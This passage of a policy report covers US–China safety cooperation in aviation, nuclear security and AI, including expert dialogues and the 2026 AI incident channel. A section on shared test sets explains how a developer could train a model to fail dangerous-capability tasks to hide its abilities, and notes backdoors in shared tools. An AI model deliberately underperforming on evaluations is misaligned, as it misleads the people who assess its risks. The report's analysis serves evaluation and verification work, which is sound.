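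The FAA has not adopted the recommendation. A ban would keep Chinese designs off the American register, but it would also remove one of COMAC's reasons to meet American standards and to let American engineers examine its work. The committee itself acknowledges that if the United States restricts only its own aerospace companies, competitors from allied countries can take over the business.

### Why Chinese flying became safer

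China had a string of airline crashes from the mid-1990s to 2002. By 2007 its recent fatal accident rates were lower than America's and Europe's, according to an article by Andy Pasztor in *The Wall Street Journal*, reposted by Wenxuecity. Chinese airlines had no fatal accidents for 4,227 days, more than 11 years, between a crash in August 2010 that killed 44 people and the China Eastern crash. *China Daily* called this the best such record in the world.

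Flying also became safer elsewhere. *Aviation Safety* found that the risk of death per boarding on scheduled passenger flights worldwide fell by more than half between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, but it singles out China for "exceptionally strong safety achievements". So China's improvement only partly reflects a global trend, and the rest needs an explanation specific to China.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies why China has done so well in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that funds the research, he said the FAA had held China up as a model while helping India improve. This is strong praise from a regulator that knew the Chinese system well, but it doesn't show how much the FAA contributed to China's success.

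The dates suggest that American training was not enough by itself. Free training began in the mid-1990s, but the Marron Institute notes that crash rates stayed high. They fell after Yang Yuanyuan took over the Chinese regulator in 2002. Yang slowed the industry's growth, insisted that airlines follow the rules and made a point of learning from foreign accidents. Pasztor credits both Yang's campaign and "significant foreign help". Foreign training may have given Yang trained people and rules to work with, but a Chinese official with authority over the airlines had to make them comply.

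Imported aircraft also explain some of the change. Two Soviet-built Tu-154s flown by Chinese airlines crashed in the 1990s, killing 221 people, and Chinese airlines later stopped flying the type. The FAA or European regulators had already approved the designs of the modern Boeing and Airbus jets that China imported. The World Nuclear Association's *Aviation Licensing and Lifetime Management* names international harmonisation of design approval as a major cause of aviation's falling accident rate. But buying American aircraft was not enough to make an airline safe. In April 2002 an Air China Boeing 767 hit a hill in South Korea, killing 129 people.

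China largely developed its own way of getting aviation staff to report mistakes. American regulators encourage pilots and technicians to report problems and protect those who do. In China, people feared punishment if they reported an error. According to Ding's early interviews, the authorities responded by imposing heavier penalties for failing to report. Ding thinks this approach brought China to a similarly rigorous standard of reporting.

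Ding is also exploring the role of commercial incentives. One airline's crash can damage the reputation of all the others, so international industry associations have reason to help their weakest members. They do this in private, where companies share safety data and pressure each other without exposing anyone to the press. The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to measure how much these associations achieve.

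American cooperation probably helped make Chinese aviation safer, because it gave China much of its technical knowledge and a tested set of rules. Domestic enforcement looks more important for the sharp improvement after 2002, since the training had started years earlier without that effect. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because the new aircraft, the training and the stricter enforcement overlapped.

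### What AI lacks

International aviation rules define an accident as an event in which somebody on board dies or is badly hurt, the aircraft suffers serious structural damage, or the aircraft goes missing. Governments can therefore count accidents and know when the duty to investigate begins. AI has no equivalent definition, and the new channel between the US and Chinese governments will need at least a working definition of an incident. Ding thinks prevention is harder in AI partly because nobody has a concrete accident scenario to work from. An AI failure may also leave no physical evidence, so the company that runs the system may be the only one that knows about it.

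The two aviation regulators also work from very similar rulebooks. China's standards for large aircraft even have the same part number, 25, as the American standards, so engineers can compare them rule by rule and list the differences. Without a shared set of rules for AI, an American official could learn little from a Chinese test result about whether a model meets American requirements.

Mutual acceptance also requires an authority on each side that can withhold approval. The FAA and the CAAC can both keep an aircraft out of service. China requires companies to register public generative AI services with its internet regulator. In the United States, no agency has to approve an AI model before release, so American officials have no approval to offer in exchange for a Chinese one.

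Aircraft buyers also add to the pressure for certification. An airline cannot use an aircraft it cannot register, and the Malaysian executive's comment shows that some customers want Western approval even where they might not need it. COMAC has pursued European certification for years, largely to attract such customers. Most people and companies that use AI models don't ask whether a foreign regulator has approved them, and anyone can download an openly published model without a regulator's permission.

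The private exchange of safety data that Ding describes would be easier to copy, since it needs neither a licensing authority nor a treaty, but it would depend on AI companies believing that a rival's accident would hurt them too. Airlines have good reason to believe this because frightened passengers may stop flying altogether. An AI company might instead expect to gain the customers its rival lost.

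## Unofficial expert dialogues

When official cooperation has stopped, as it did on nuclear security, the discussion has often moved to unofficial meetings. Participants can't commit their governments, but they can learn how specialists in the other country think and try to interest their own government in what they heard.

### How a dialogue works

A think tank or university on each side usually convenes an unofficial dialogue, and foundations or a government agency pay for it. From 2004 to 2019, two linked Track 1.5 dialogues on nuclear weapons policy met 22 times, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) reports that a Pentagon agency spent about $5 million on them. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) identifies the main Chinese partners as think tanks affiliated with the military and the foreign ministry. Participants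 in unofficial dialogues can't make promises for their governments, but they may still be close to people in power.

The organisers choose the participants, but both governments can keep people away. Chinese hosts need approval to hold a meeting in Beijing, and Chinese participants need visas to attend one in the United States. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, writes in a chapter of Roberts's report that visas became harder to get in the late 2010s. Yao adds that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports, which made others less keen to come.

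Officials attend these dialogues in a private capacity, the press stays out, and the two sides may agree on a short news release. Pugwash (2019), an international network of scientists that works on arms control, held a meeting in Shanghai in 2019 where participants could report what was said but not who said it. The organisers did not seek consensus, but those of some other dialogues do. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record dialogue on the digital economy, held in Beijing in October 2025, and contains recommendations that both delegations accepted.

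The dialogues' results reach governments through officials who attend, reports to sponsors and private briefings. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in a dialogue on AI, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability" and can use or ignore whatever the experts suggest. Deniability lets people try out ideas safely, but it also makes influence very hard to trace, because an official who adopts an idea has no reason to say where it came from.

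### The Stanford workshops

Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation held six workshops with Chinese nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2019. Its main partner was the strategic studies centre of China's weapons academy. Hecker, who joined Stanford in 2005, could invite old colleagues, including Hu Side, outside the lab-to-lab framework. American laboratory specialists also attended, so some of the work that stopped in 1999 resumed at a university.

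*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that the MacArthur Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation paid for most of the programme, and that a Pentagon research project supported the first phase. The organisers worried about giving away technology, so they largely avoided the design of detectors and alarms and instead asked what threats a security system must handle and how well it must perform. They reasoned that China could already build whatever equipment it wanted, so a shared view of the danger would be more useful.

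Their main method was systems analysis. The two sides would first agree on a model, for instance of how smuggled material passes through a port and where guards might find it. Each side could then add its own estimates of what smugglers can do and how often a detector would miss them. If their conclusions differed, they could see which estimate caused the difference.

The first workshop, in June 2014, compared Chinese and American studies of nuclear terrorism. Participants became interested in nuclear forensics, the analysis of radioactive material to find out where it came from. American forensics experts briefed the group that October. Three studies followed. A Chinese specialist examined detection at ports, and Americans examined how to search a wide area and how to build up a forensics capability. The group discussed the results in June 2016.

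The next two workshops were exercises designed to draw in younger specialists. In August 2016, small groups imagined how terrorists with different levels of skill might obtain radioactive material and spread it in a fictional city, then assessed the risk of each plot. In December 2017, participants worked out some of these plots in more detail and tested which combinations of radiation detectors would catch the material in time. A US government office for nuclear detection helped develop the second exercise and supported the young American laboratory staff who attended.

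The last two workshops, in September 2018 and October 2019, dealt with North Korea. Participants compared satellite images of its nuclear sites and discussed how inspectors could verify that it was dismantling its weapons.

At first, Hecker's meetings with Chinese colleagues alternated between Beijing and California. After 2013, Hecker writes, the Chinese participants faced severe limits on foreign travel, so the workshops took place at Stanford's centre at Peking University, though a few senior Chinese colleagues could still visit California. Holding the workshops in China kept the programme going through the tariffs and nuclear export restrictions of 2018. It also made them depend on Americans being able to enter China, and the pandemic stopped the workshops in early 2020. Brandt and Hecker call this a pause, but they mention no restart in their summary, written almost four years later.

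The organisers say the programme strengthened relations between the two countries' defence nuclear communities. They admit success is hard to measure, but point to good attendance, frequent endorsements and new bureaucratic arrangements that Chinese colleagues made to keep the work going when official policy seemed to block it. The new arrangements are the best evidence because they required some effort from the Chinese side. But all three show only that participants valued the meetings, not that a port installed better detectors or that either government changed a plan.

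Hecker reports that both sides passed what they learned to their governments, and believes this helped the governments better understand nuclear terrorism and North Korea. But he briefed every US administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on North Korea, and concedes that the briefings had little effect on policy.

### What Roberts found

Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official who runs a research centre at the Livermore laboratory, assessed the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, not Stanford's. He attended most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them, so he too was judging his own work. Hecker summarises Roberts's report as finding that the dialogues improved understanding but produced no sustained change in policy. Roberts is more positive and calls the process "a success" that exceeded expectations, but the details he gives largely support Hecker's summary.

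The two sides slowly came to understand each other better. Santoro recalls that Chinese experts at first avoided the word "deterrence" because it suggested blackmail to them, and the two sides spent years defining terms. Americans later learned that in 2008 China had reviewed its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and decided to keep it. They also learned why China dismissed US assurances that American missile defences could not stop a large attack. China planned to retaliate with the few missiles that survived a first strike, and even a small defence might stop those.

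The United States did not change its assurances in response. Roberts writes that American policy "has not been adaptive" to what participants learned. He lists informing US policy among the achievements, partly by testing reactions to ideas, but names no decision that resulted. The dialogues also failed to lead to regular official talks on nuclear weapons, which Washington increasingly saw as their purpose.

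Better understanding didn't always reduce danger. American participants said they worried about China keeping nuclear and conventional missiles at the same sites, since an attack on one kind could hit the other. The Chinese participants replied that this worry made China more confident in the practice.

China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after the United States imposed sanctions on a Chinese military procurement department. In 2019 the Pentagon agency ended its funding. Fewer senior Chinese officers were attending, and American officials did not want unofficial talks to become a permanent substitute for official ones. Stanford's workshops continued in both years. They had foundation funding, depended less on generals attending, and had no sponsor threatening to leave unless China agreed to official talks. Their subjects were also easier, because both governments fear terrorists, whereas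 each regards the other's nuclear forces as a threat. With only two programmes to compare, we cannot tell which difference mattered most.

### Dialogues on AI

The longest-running of the AI dialogues described here, between the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), began in October 2019. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded it, and the two teams have met in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. At the fourteenth round, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 participants discussed AI misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, and what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS, *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI*, 2026). By the tests used for the older programmes, this dialogue continued,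 including during the more than two years after May 2024 when the governments held no official AI talks (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

Its main products are reports from each side and three reports on terminology. The American and Chinese teams each wrote a glossary so that they could see what the other meant by a term. This is sensible, given how long the nuclear experts misunderstood each other, but the glossaries don't commit either side to anything.

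The dialogue might have contributed to one official statement. In November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Seven months earlier, two of the American participants had reported that those in the dialogue agreed on the same principle. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* had also urged a common understanding that only humans can make launch decisions.

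The dialogue came before the statement, but the White House already had the idea. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quotes an analyst who said, a year before the statement, that the White House wanted to talk to China about limiting AI in nuclear command. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) argues that each government favoured the principle for its own reasons and that they negotiated only when and how to announce it. The dialogue may have shown American officials that China would probably agree, but there is no public evidence that it supplied the idea.

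In a second possible case, Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Tsinghua side, wrote an essay before the May 2026 summit calling for stronger communication channels on major AI incidents. The essay appears in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up such a channel. But officials probably did not need a think tank to suggest one, because AI incidents were becoming more frequent and governments have used hotlines for other dangers since the Cold War.

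The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent scientists, mainly from China and the West, and publish joint statements. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The group first met in Britain in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Venice, it asked states to prepare for AI emergencies and to support research on independent ways to check developers' safety claims (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2024). In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people, and called for international cooperation to keep advanced systems under human control (IDAIS).

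These statements are public and specific enough to compare with later official texts. No agreement between the US and Chinese governments appears to cite them. Similar wording in a later text would be weak evidence of influence, since many of the scientists involved also advise governments and publish their views elsewhere.

Other meetings have produced less that concerns the two governments directly:

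- Singapore hosted scientific exchanges on AI safety in 2025 and 2026 that set out shared research priorities. The first involved more than 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists contributors from Fudan University and the Chinese company Huawei. The text guides researchers and funders, and binds neither Washington nor Beijing.
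- A Track 1.5 dialogue met in Beijing in August 2026, with Chinese government agencies and the Asia Society, an American nonprofit. AI was one subject among several, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).
- Tsinghua also held four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, and Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) reports the results. China's AI specialists therefore have Western partners even when American ones can't come.

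### Influence, candour and intelligence

Sceptics doubt that the participants have any influence, with good reason, judging by the nuclear record. China's experts apparently all agreed that Beijing should accept an American invitation to official talks on nuclear stability, but the Communist Party rejected their advice. In AI, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had run for more than four years when officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, an American participant in the dialogue, nonetheless calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations (Brookings). The dialogue's experts were well placed to warn officials of this, but either they didn't or the officials didn't listen.

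Edelman's answer is that busy officials have no time for long studies and rely on outsiders for ideas. This plausibly explains why governments might use a dialogue, but it doesn't show that they have. People who attend may also expect too much. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* found in a 2026 survey that Track 2 participants were more hopeful than specialists in US–China relations about official AI talks on nearly every topic. The specialists saw a better than even chance of a productive dialogue on only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software.

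Another complaint, that Chinese participants merely repeat official positions, is only partly true. They mostly did so in the first nuclear meetings, Santoro writes, and on arms control Roberts heard the same arguments in the late 2010s as in the 1990s. Americans recited their positions too. But after several years Chinese experts were openly disagreeing with each other about how many weapons China needed, which no official statement would have revealed. What participants publish is a poor guide to what they say in private. Xiao's essay calls for "a shift in mindset" in Washington but not in Beijing, yet a Chinese scholar might well be franker in a closed meeting. The nuclear experts took years to become this candid, and they lost much of that candour when relations worsened and senior people stopped attending.

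People who suspect that dialogues serve to collect intelligence are partly right, because the dialogues are openly meant for learning about the other side. The American sponsors of the nuclear dialogues wanted to know what Chinese officials would discuss, what they would avoid and why, according to the Pacific Forum (2024), which helped run them. Some Americans think China gained more because US participants shared more. Santoro answers that the United States already publishes much of what its experts explained, while China publishes little, so Americans had more to learn from conversation.

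That defence works for policy, which governments often want their rivals to understand. It is weaker for technical details, and the line between discussion and access matters more in AI. In 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because the model could find unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander report that a Chinese think tank asked for access and Anthropic's chief executive refused. Experts can discuss how to test such a model without being given access to it. Stanford's organisers drew a similar line when they discussed threats and left out the design of equipment, but such a rule cannot stop a participant from revealing too much in informal conversation.

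## What safety knowledge rivals can share

Dialogues need rules like Stanford's about what to leave out, because some safety knowledge gives away more than the rest. Ding (2024) argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that what rivals can tell each other about nuclear weapons safety depends largely on the technology. A country can share the concept of a simple safety device, and the other country's engineers can then build their own. A complex device is part of the weapon, so an expert can hardly explain it without also describing the weapon. The receiving engineers also need tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together, and weapons scientists won't work that closely with a rival's scientists until the two sides trust each other.

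### Four cases from nuclear weapons

In the four cases Ding examines, the United States shared safety technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s and with Russia from the 1990s, but withheld it from China and Pakistan. Much of this history concerns permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that China had asked for.

The United States developed PALs because it kept many nuclear weapons on allied bases in Europe. In 1960 Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos physicist who later visited Lop Nur, saw a lone American sentry guarding bombs on an ally's aircraft and came home wanting a lock for the bombs. President John F. Kennedy decided in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) to buy PALs for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

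The first PALs were little more than combination locks on the circuit that arms the weapon. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech. A Soviet engineer who heard the idea could design a lock for Soviet bombs without learning how American bombs worked.

Because a thief with tools and time might get around a simple lock, designers put later PALs deep inside the weapon and made them shut down after several wrong codes. Designing such a lock requires knowing how the weapon fires, so an American who explained one in detail would reveal something about American warheads, and a Chinese engineer who asked for advice on fitting one would reveal something about China's.

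China's request reached Washington through Agnew, who by 1982 was running a private company. Energy Department officials answered that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, which Agnew thought very short-sighted, according to Hecker. The treaty argument was weak. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China tested its first bomb before 1967. American secrecy law, which restricts information about weapon design, was a more serious obstacle.

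It was also unclear what a PAL was, because the name covers everything from a combination lock to a system deep inside the warhead. Hecker does not specify in his account of the request which kind China wanted. The basic idea had been public for 20 years, so the Chinese scientists probably wanted practical details.

PALs are also easy to confuse with features that prevent accidents. In 1994 Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues told the Energy Department that Chinese warheads apparently lacked two such features. One is a design that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point. The other is an explosive that fire or impact will not easily set off. The group also offered the opinion that China might by then have had Russian help with PALs.

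Chinese scientists showed interest in working on weapon safety, even though this risked exposing weak points in their own weapons. Washington feared espionage and left the subject out of the lab-to-lab programme, so China continued the work alone. China says it first demonstrated a safer explosive in its last nuclear test, in July 1996. Its use of a nuclear test for this suggests that some safety features depend closely on the rest of the weapon.

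Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might steal one. The United States still withheld its PAL technology. According to RAND's commentary *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), this was partly because American policymakers feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, which could increase the overall danger. The treaty was also a stronger objection in this case, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state. Pakistani officials, meanwhile, suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

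The United States cooperated much more with Russia. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992 and worked together on physics. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about the safety and security of warheads, and their specialists worked under it into the 2000s. Hecker found that joint work in basic science could lead to work on more sensitive subjects. Ding thinks this kind of cooperation built the trust that the United States lacked with China and Pakistan.

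### Technology or politics

Political friendship is a poor explanation for these cases. The United States explained its locks to the Soviet Union at one of the most dangerous moments of the Cold War. It turned China down in 1982, when both countries were trying to contain the Soviet Union, and turned Pakistan down when Pakistan was an ally in the war in Afghanistan. Ding's theory fits better, because the United States shared the one clearly simple device with an enemy and the complex ones only with the country whose scientists had worked closely with Americans.

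Fear is a better explanation than friendship for whom the United States helped. The Soviet arsenal could destroy the United States, and in the 1990s many Americans feared that a bankrupt Russia would lose control of its weapons. China's arsenal was small and its government stable, so helping China was less urgent. Pakistan is the exception, because its weapons worried Washington a great deal after 2001 and Washington still refused. But the treaty and the worry about launch readiness could explain that refusal, even if complexity and trust played no part.

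Russia and China are also hard to compare because China had far less experience with nuclear testing. The United States had carried out 1,054 tests and the Soviet Union 715, while China carried out about 45. Hecker writes that Americans and Russians worked together as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn". The Americans therefore risked less by talking to the Russians, regardless of how much they trusted them.

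Trust also depends partly on political decisions. In February 1994, Chinese weapons scientists touring the American laboratories asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the 1990 visit to Lop Nur, and the Energy Department refused. The agencies then kept basic science out of the joint programme, although the Americans and Russians had begun with it. So Ding is probably right that complex technology needs more trust, but governments did much to decide which scientists could build that trust. We can't separate the effects of complexity and politics any further with four cases, only one of which involves a simple device.

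RAND concludes from the same history that Americans should get to know Chinese AI specialists now, in case they need to cooperate later. It credits earlier contact even for the success with the Soviet Union. That seems doubtful, because the lock involved was simple enough to describe in a speech, but the later exchange with Russia does support RAND's advice.

### Four risks in AI safety research

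Most AI safety methods are software or written procedures, so they are easier to copy than a lock inside a warhead. Some of them also reveal or improve the system they are supposed to make safe. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks:

- Joint research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
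- It could help the rival more than it helps the country in the lead.
- It could expose sensitive information about something other than AI. Researchers who want to estimate how much damage AI could do to a country's computer networks may need to know where those networks are weak.
- It could give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of work for these risks. They judge verification and protocols easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations, though they don't advise against trying to share the other two.

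| Area | Example | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's hardware and security; a partner could build in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments and companies could shape the rules to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Sharing testing software or a computing cluster | A partner could tamper with the software or misuse the computers |
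| Evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Tests of dangerous abilities could guide a developer who wants those abilities, and could reveal secrets |

Protocols are good candidates for cooperation because they consist mostly of what both sides already know. Verification is a good candidate for a similar reason, since the parties can limit it to claims they have already made to each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors in verification tools, they suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws.

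The ranking rests on the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues, not on a record of joint projects, and every area has easy and hard projects. Some verification schemes rely on mechanisms in the chips that train AI models. Engineers may need detailed knowledge of the chip to design such a mechanism, so by Ding's reasoning the mechanism would be about as hard to share as an advanced PAL. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite proposals for separate devices that would work with any chip. By contrast, they think that shared software for running tests carries few of the risks of the tests themselves, even though infrastructure is one of their harder areas. A government should therefore choose a project by what the partner would have to see in order to use it, not by its research area.

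### A test method and a test set

Suppose American and Chinese testers both want to know whether a new model can help someone break into computer networks. They could share a published method that explains how to set up the test, how many attempts to allow, how to score the results and how to check whether the model saw the questions during training. Britain's AI Security Institute already publishes Inspect, a software package for running such tests. Or the testers could share a full set of dangerous tasks, with solutions and the prompts that make a model perform best.

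The published method does little to advance AI because it measures a model without improving it. It gives neither country an advantage because both can already read it, and it doesn't have to mention any real network. A partner could try to slip harmful code into the shared software, but anyone can inspect the code.

The test set is riskier on all four counts. A developer could keep adjusting a model until it solved the tasks, or train the model on them directly, as RAND warns about tests of hacking ability. The prompts are valuable too. Bucknall and colleagues note that testers drew out a model's best performance by telling it to "think step by step", a technique some developers later built into their products. Tasks based on real weaknesses would show the rival where to attack. If the two countries tested models together, each might also need privileged access to the other's models and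 computers.

Sharing the tasks can also ruin them as a test. Suppose a model can solve 30% of the tasks, and its developer trains it on half of them until it solves every task in that half. If its ability on the other half stays the same, it will score 65% overall. A developer that wanted to hide the ability could instead train the model to fail on that half, which would lower the score to 15%, even though the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

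The two countries could avoid this by agreeing on a method and keeping their own tasks secret. Each would test its own models and report the scores, perhaps after both had run a harmless practice set to check that they were applying the method the same way. As with the early PALs, each side would take the idea and build its own version. But neither could tell whether the other had reported its scores honestly. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on audits whose results an outsider could verify, and note early work on secure systems that can run a test without revealing its contents.

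Even honest scores may mislead if one team is less skilled at testing. A tester who writes poor prompts will conclude that a model is safer than it is, and written instructions may not be enough to correct this. Testers would learn most by watching more experienced colleagues work. This raises Ding's problem again, because knowing how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities is some of a testing team's most useful and most sensitive knowledge.

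### The objection that cooperation strengthens a rival

Some critics would object to sharing safety knowledge even if no secrets leaked. RAND points out that much safety research also makes AI more useful. Developers use human ratings to train models to behave well, but the same technique can train a model to follow Communist Party ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which help developers who can't buy enough advanced chips. RAND also worries that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army might, for instance, start relying on an AI system that was safer than before but still not safe enough.

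This last worry assumes that China would otherwise hold back. The history of its nuclear power industry gives some reason to doubt that. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, which is very critical of nuclear cooperation, argues that Chinese officials put rapid expansion ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up. If Chinese AI companies behave the same way, withholding safety knowledge will make their systems less safe but won't much reduce how many they build. RAND's worry is more convincing for military uses, because commanders have good reason not to use a weapon they can't control.

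RAND accepts that Chinese researchers will probably discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI begins to improve much faster. It prefers cooperation on nontechnical subjects, such as managing risks, defining dangerous thresholds and reporting incidents. Americans could learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND concedes that even nontechnical help could encourage faster deployment, so its advice addresses leaks better than it addresses that risk.

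Congressional critics make a broader case. *Containment Breach* (2025), which the House Select Committee on China published jointly with the House intelligence committee, examined research supported by the US Energy Department. It counted about 4,350 papers between June 2023 and June 2025 that involved research relationships with Chinese institutions. About 2,200 of them involved what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base. The subjects included AI, quantum sensing and nuclear science. John Moolenaar, who chairs the committee, said the department had made taxpayers pay for "the military rise of our nation's foremost adversary", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

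The committee worries about the transfer of skills as well as documents. It cites a review that found that more than 160 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos later returned to China to support research there, some of it on hypersonic weapons and quieter submarines. It also rejects the usual argument that basic research is harmless because it is unclassified. It argues that China's government deliberately collects foreign know-how through open contacts while limiting foreigners' access to its own research.

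The number of joint papers shows how common the contacts are, but it doesn't measure what China gained from them or what the Americans learned in return. The committee's definition of the defence base is also wide, and includes the police and every university that China's defence science agency helps to run. The committee did not separate safety research from other research, so a paper on preventing accidents would count the same as one on explosives. The returning scientists are better evidence, because they show how knowledge can reach weapons programmes without theft.

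Moolenaar has introduced a bill that would deny federal science funding to researchers who work with Chinese institutions considered a security risk. The Taipei Times reported that the committee also recommended a standard way to assess each project's risks and more information sharing between agencies. Case-by-case assessment suits safety research better than a ban because reviewers could distinguish sharing an incident form from sharing a set of hacking tasks.

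### Hecker's reply

Hecker replies to such critics that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than it wanted any particular secret. He argues that information about a particular weapon soon goes out of date, while knowing how to run a good laboratory can stay useful forever.

On a visit to China in October 1981, Louis Rosen, who ran a large physics facility at Los Alamos, was asked by vice-premier Fang Yi how he would bring Chinese science up to the level of the West. Rosen suggested sending hundreds of the brightest young scientists abroad each year, for at least a year each, to absorb the environment in which good science is done. Los Alamos then took some of them for basic research. Hecker writes that returning scientists later brought home American habits, such as checking computer models against experiments. China's weapons academy also built its own graduate school,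 partly so that older weapons scientists could pass on their tacit knowledge. The school had 1,266 students by the end of 2021.

This is a good answer to the charge that China simply copied American weapons, but it does little to rebut the charge that cooperation strengthened a rival. In some ways it supports that charge, because people also learn to run a better weapons laboratory through the close contact that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex safety technology.

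Hecker's argument about what happened after 1999 is stronger. The weapons academy lost its contact with the American laboratories but modernised anyway, and the United States lost one of its few ways of seeing the academy's work. The break may have slowed China's progress, but perhaps not by much, because Chinese students kept learning at American universities and the academy may already have learned the most important lessons. Nobody can say how quickly the academy would have developed without any American contact.

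China has less to learn about building AI laboratories than it had to learn about building nuclear ones in 1981, because RAND counted China's AI systems among the most advanced in the world in January 2025. American safety specialists could still teach Chinese colleagues how to run a good testing team. A team that learned to draw dangerous abilities out of a model could use the same skill for a military customer, who would have much less use for skill in recording and reporting accidents.

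## The government channel on AI

American and Chinese officials first held talks devoted to AI in 2024, let them lapse for more than two years, and resumed them in September 2026. They have since agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither government has yet shown that the channel is working.

### From Geneva to Washington

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covered only the final decision, so an AI system could still sort radar data or recommend a strike. Neither government offered the other a way to verify that it was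 complying.

President Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at the Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume official talks, but two months later their governments had announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Worry about AI had grown in both capitals since Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April.

The new talks began on 20 September as an addition to a trade negotiation. He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer in New York, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, which is true only if the earlier Geneva talks are excluded.

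Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September and produced the written agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. Trump sounded less keen than his officials. On the second day of the visit, he posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his administration's name for AI in general, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. On 29 September, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

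### The two governments' texts

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed in Washington. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

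| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agreed to establish" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not defined | Not defined |

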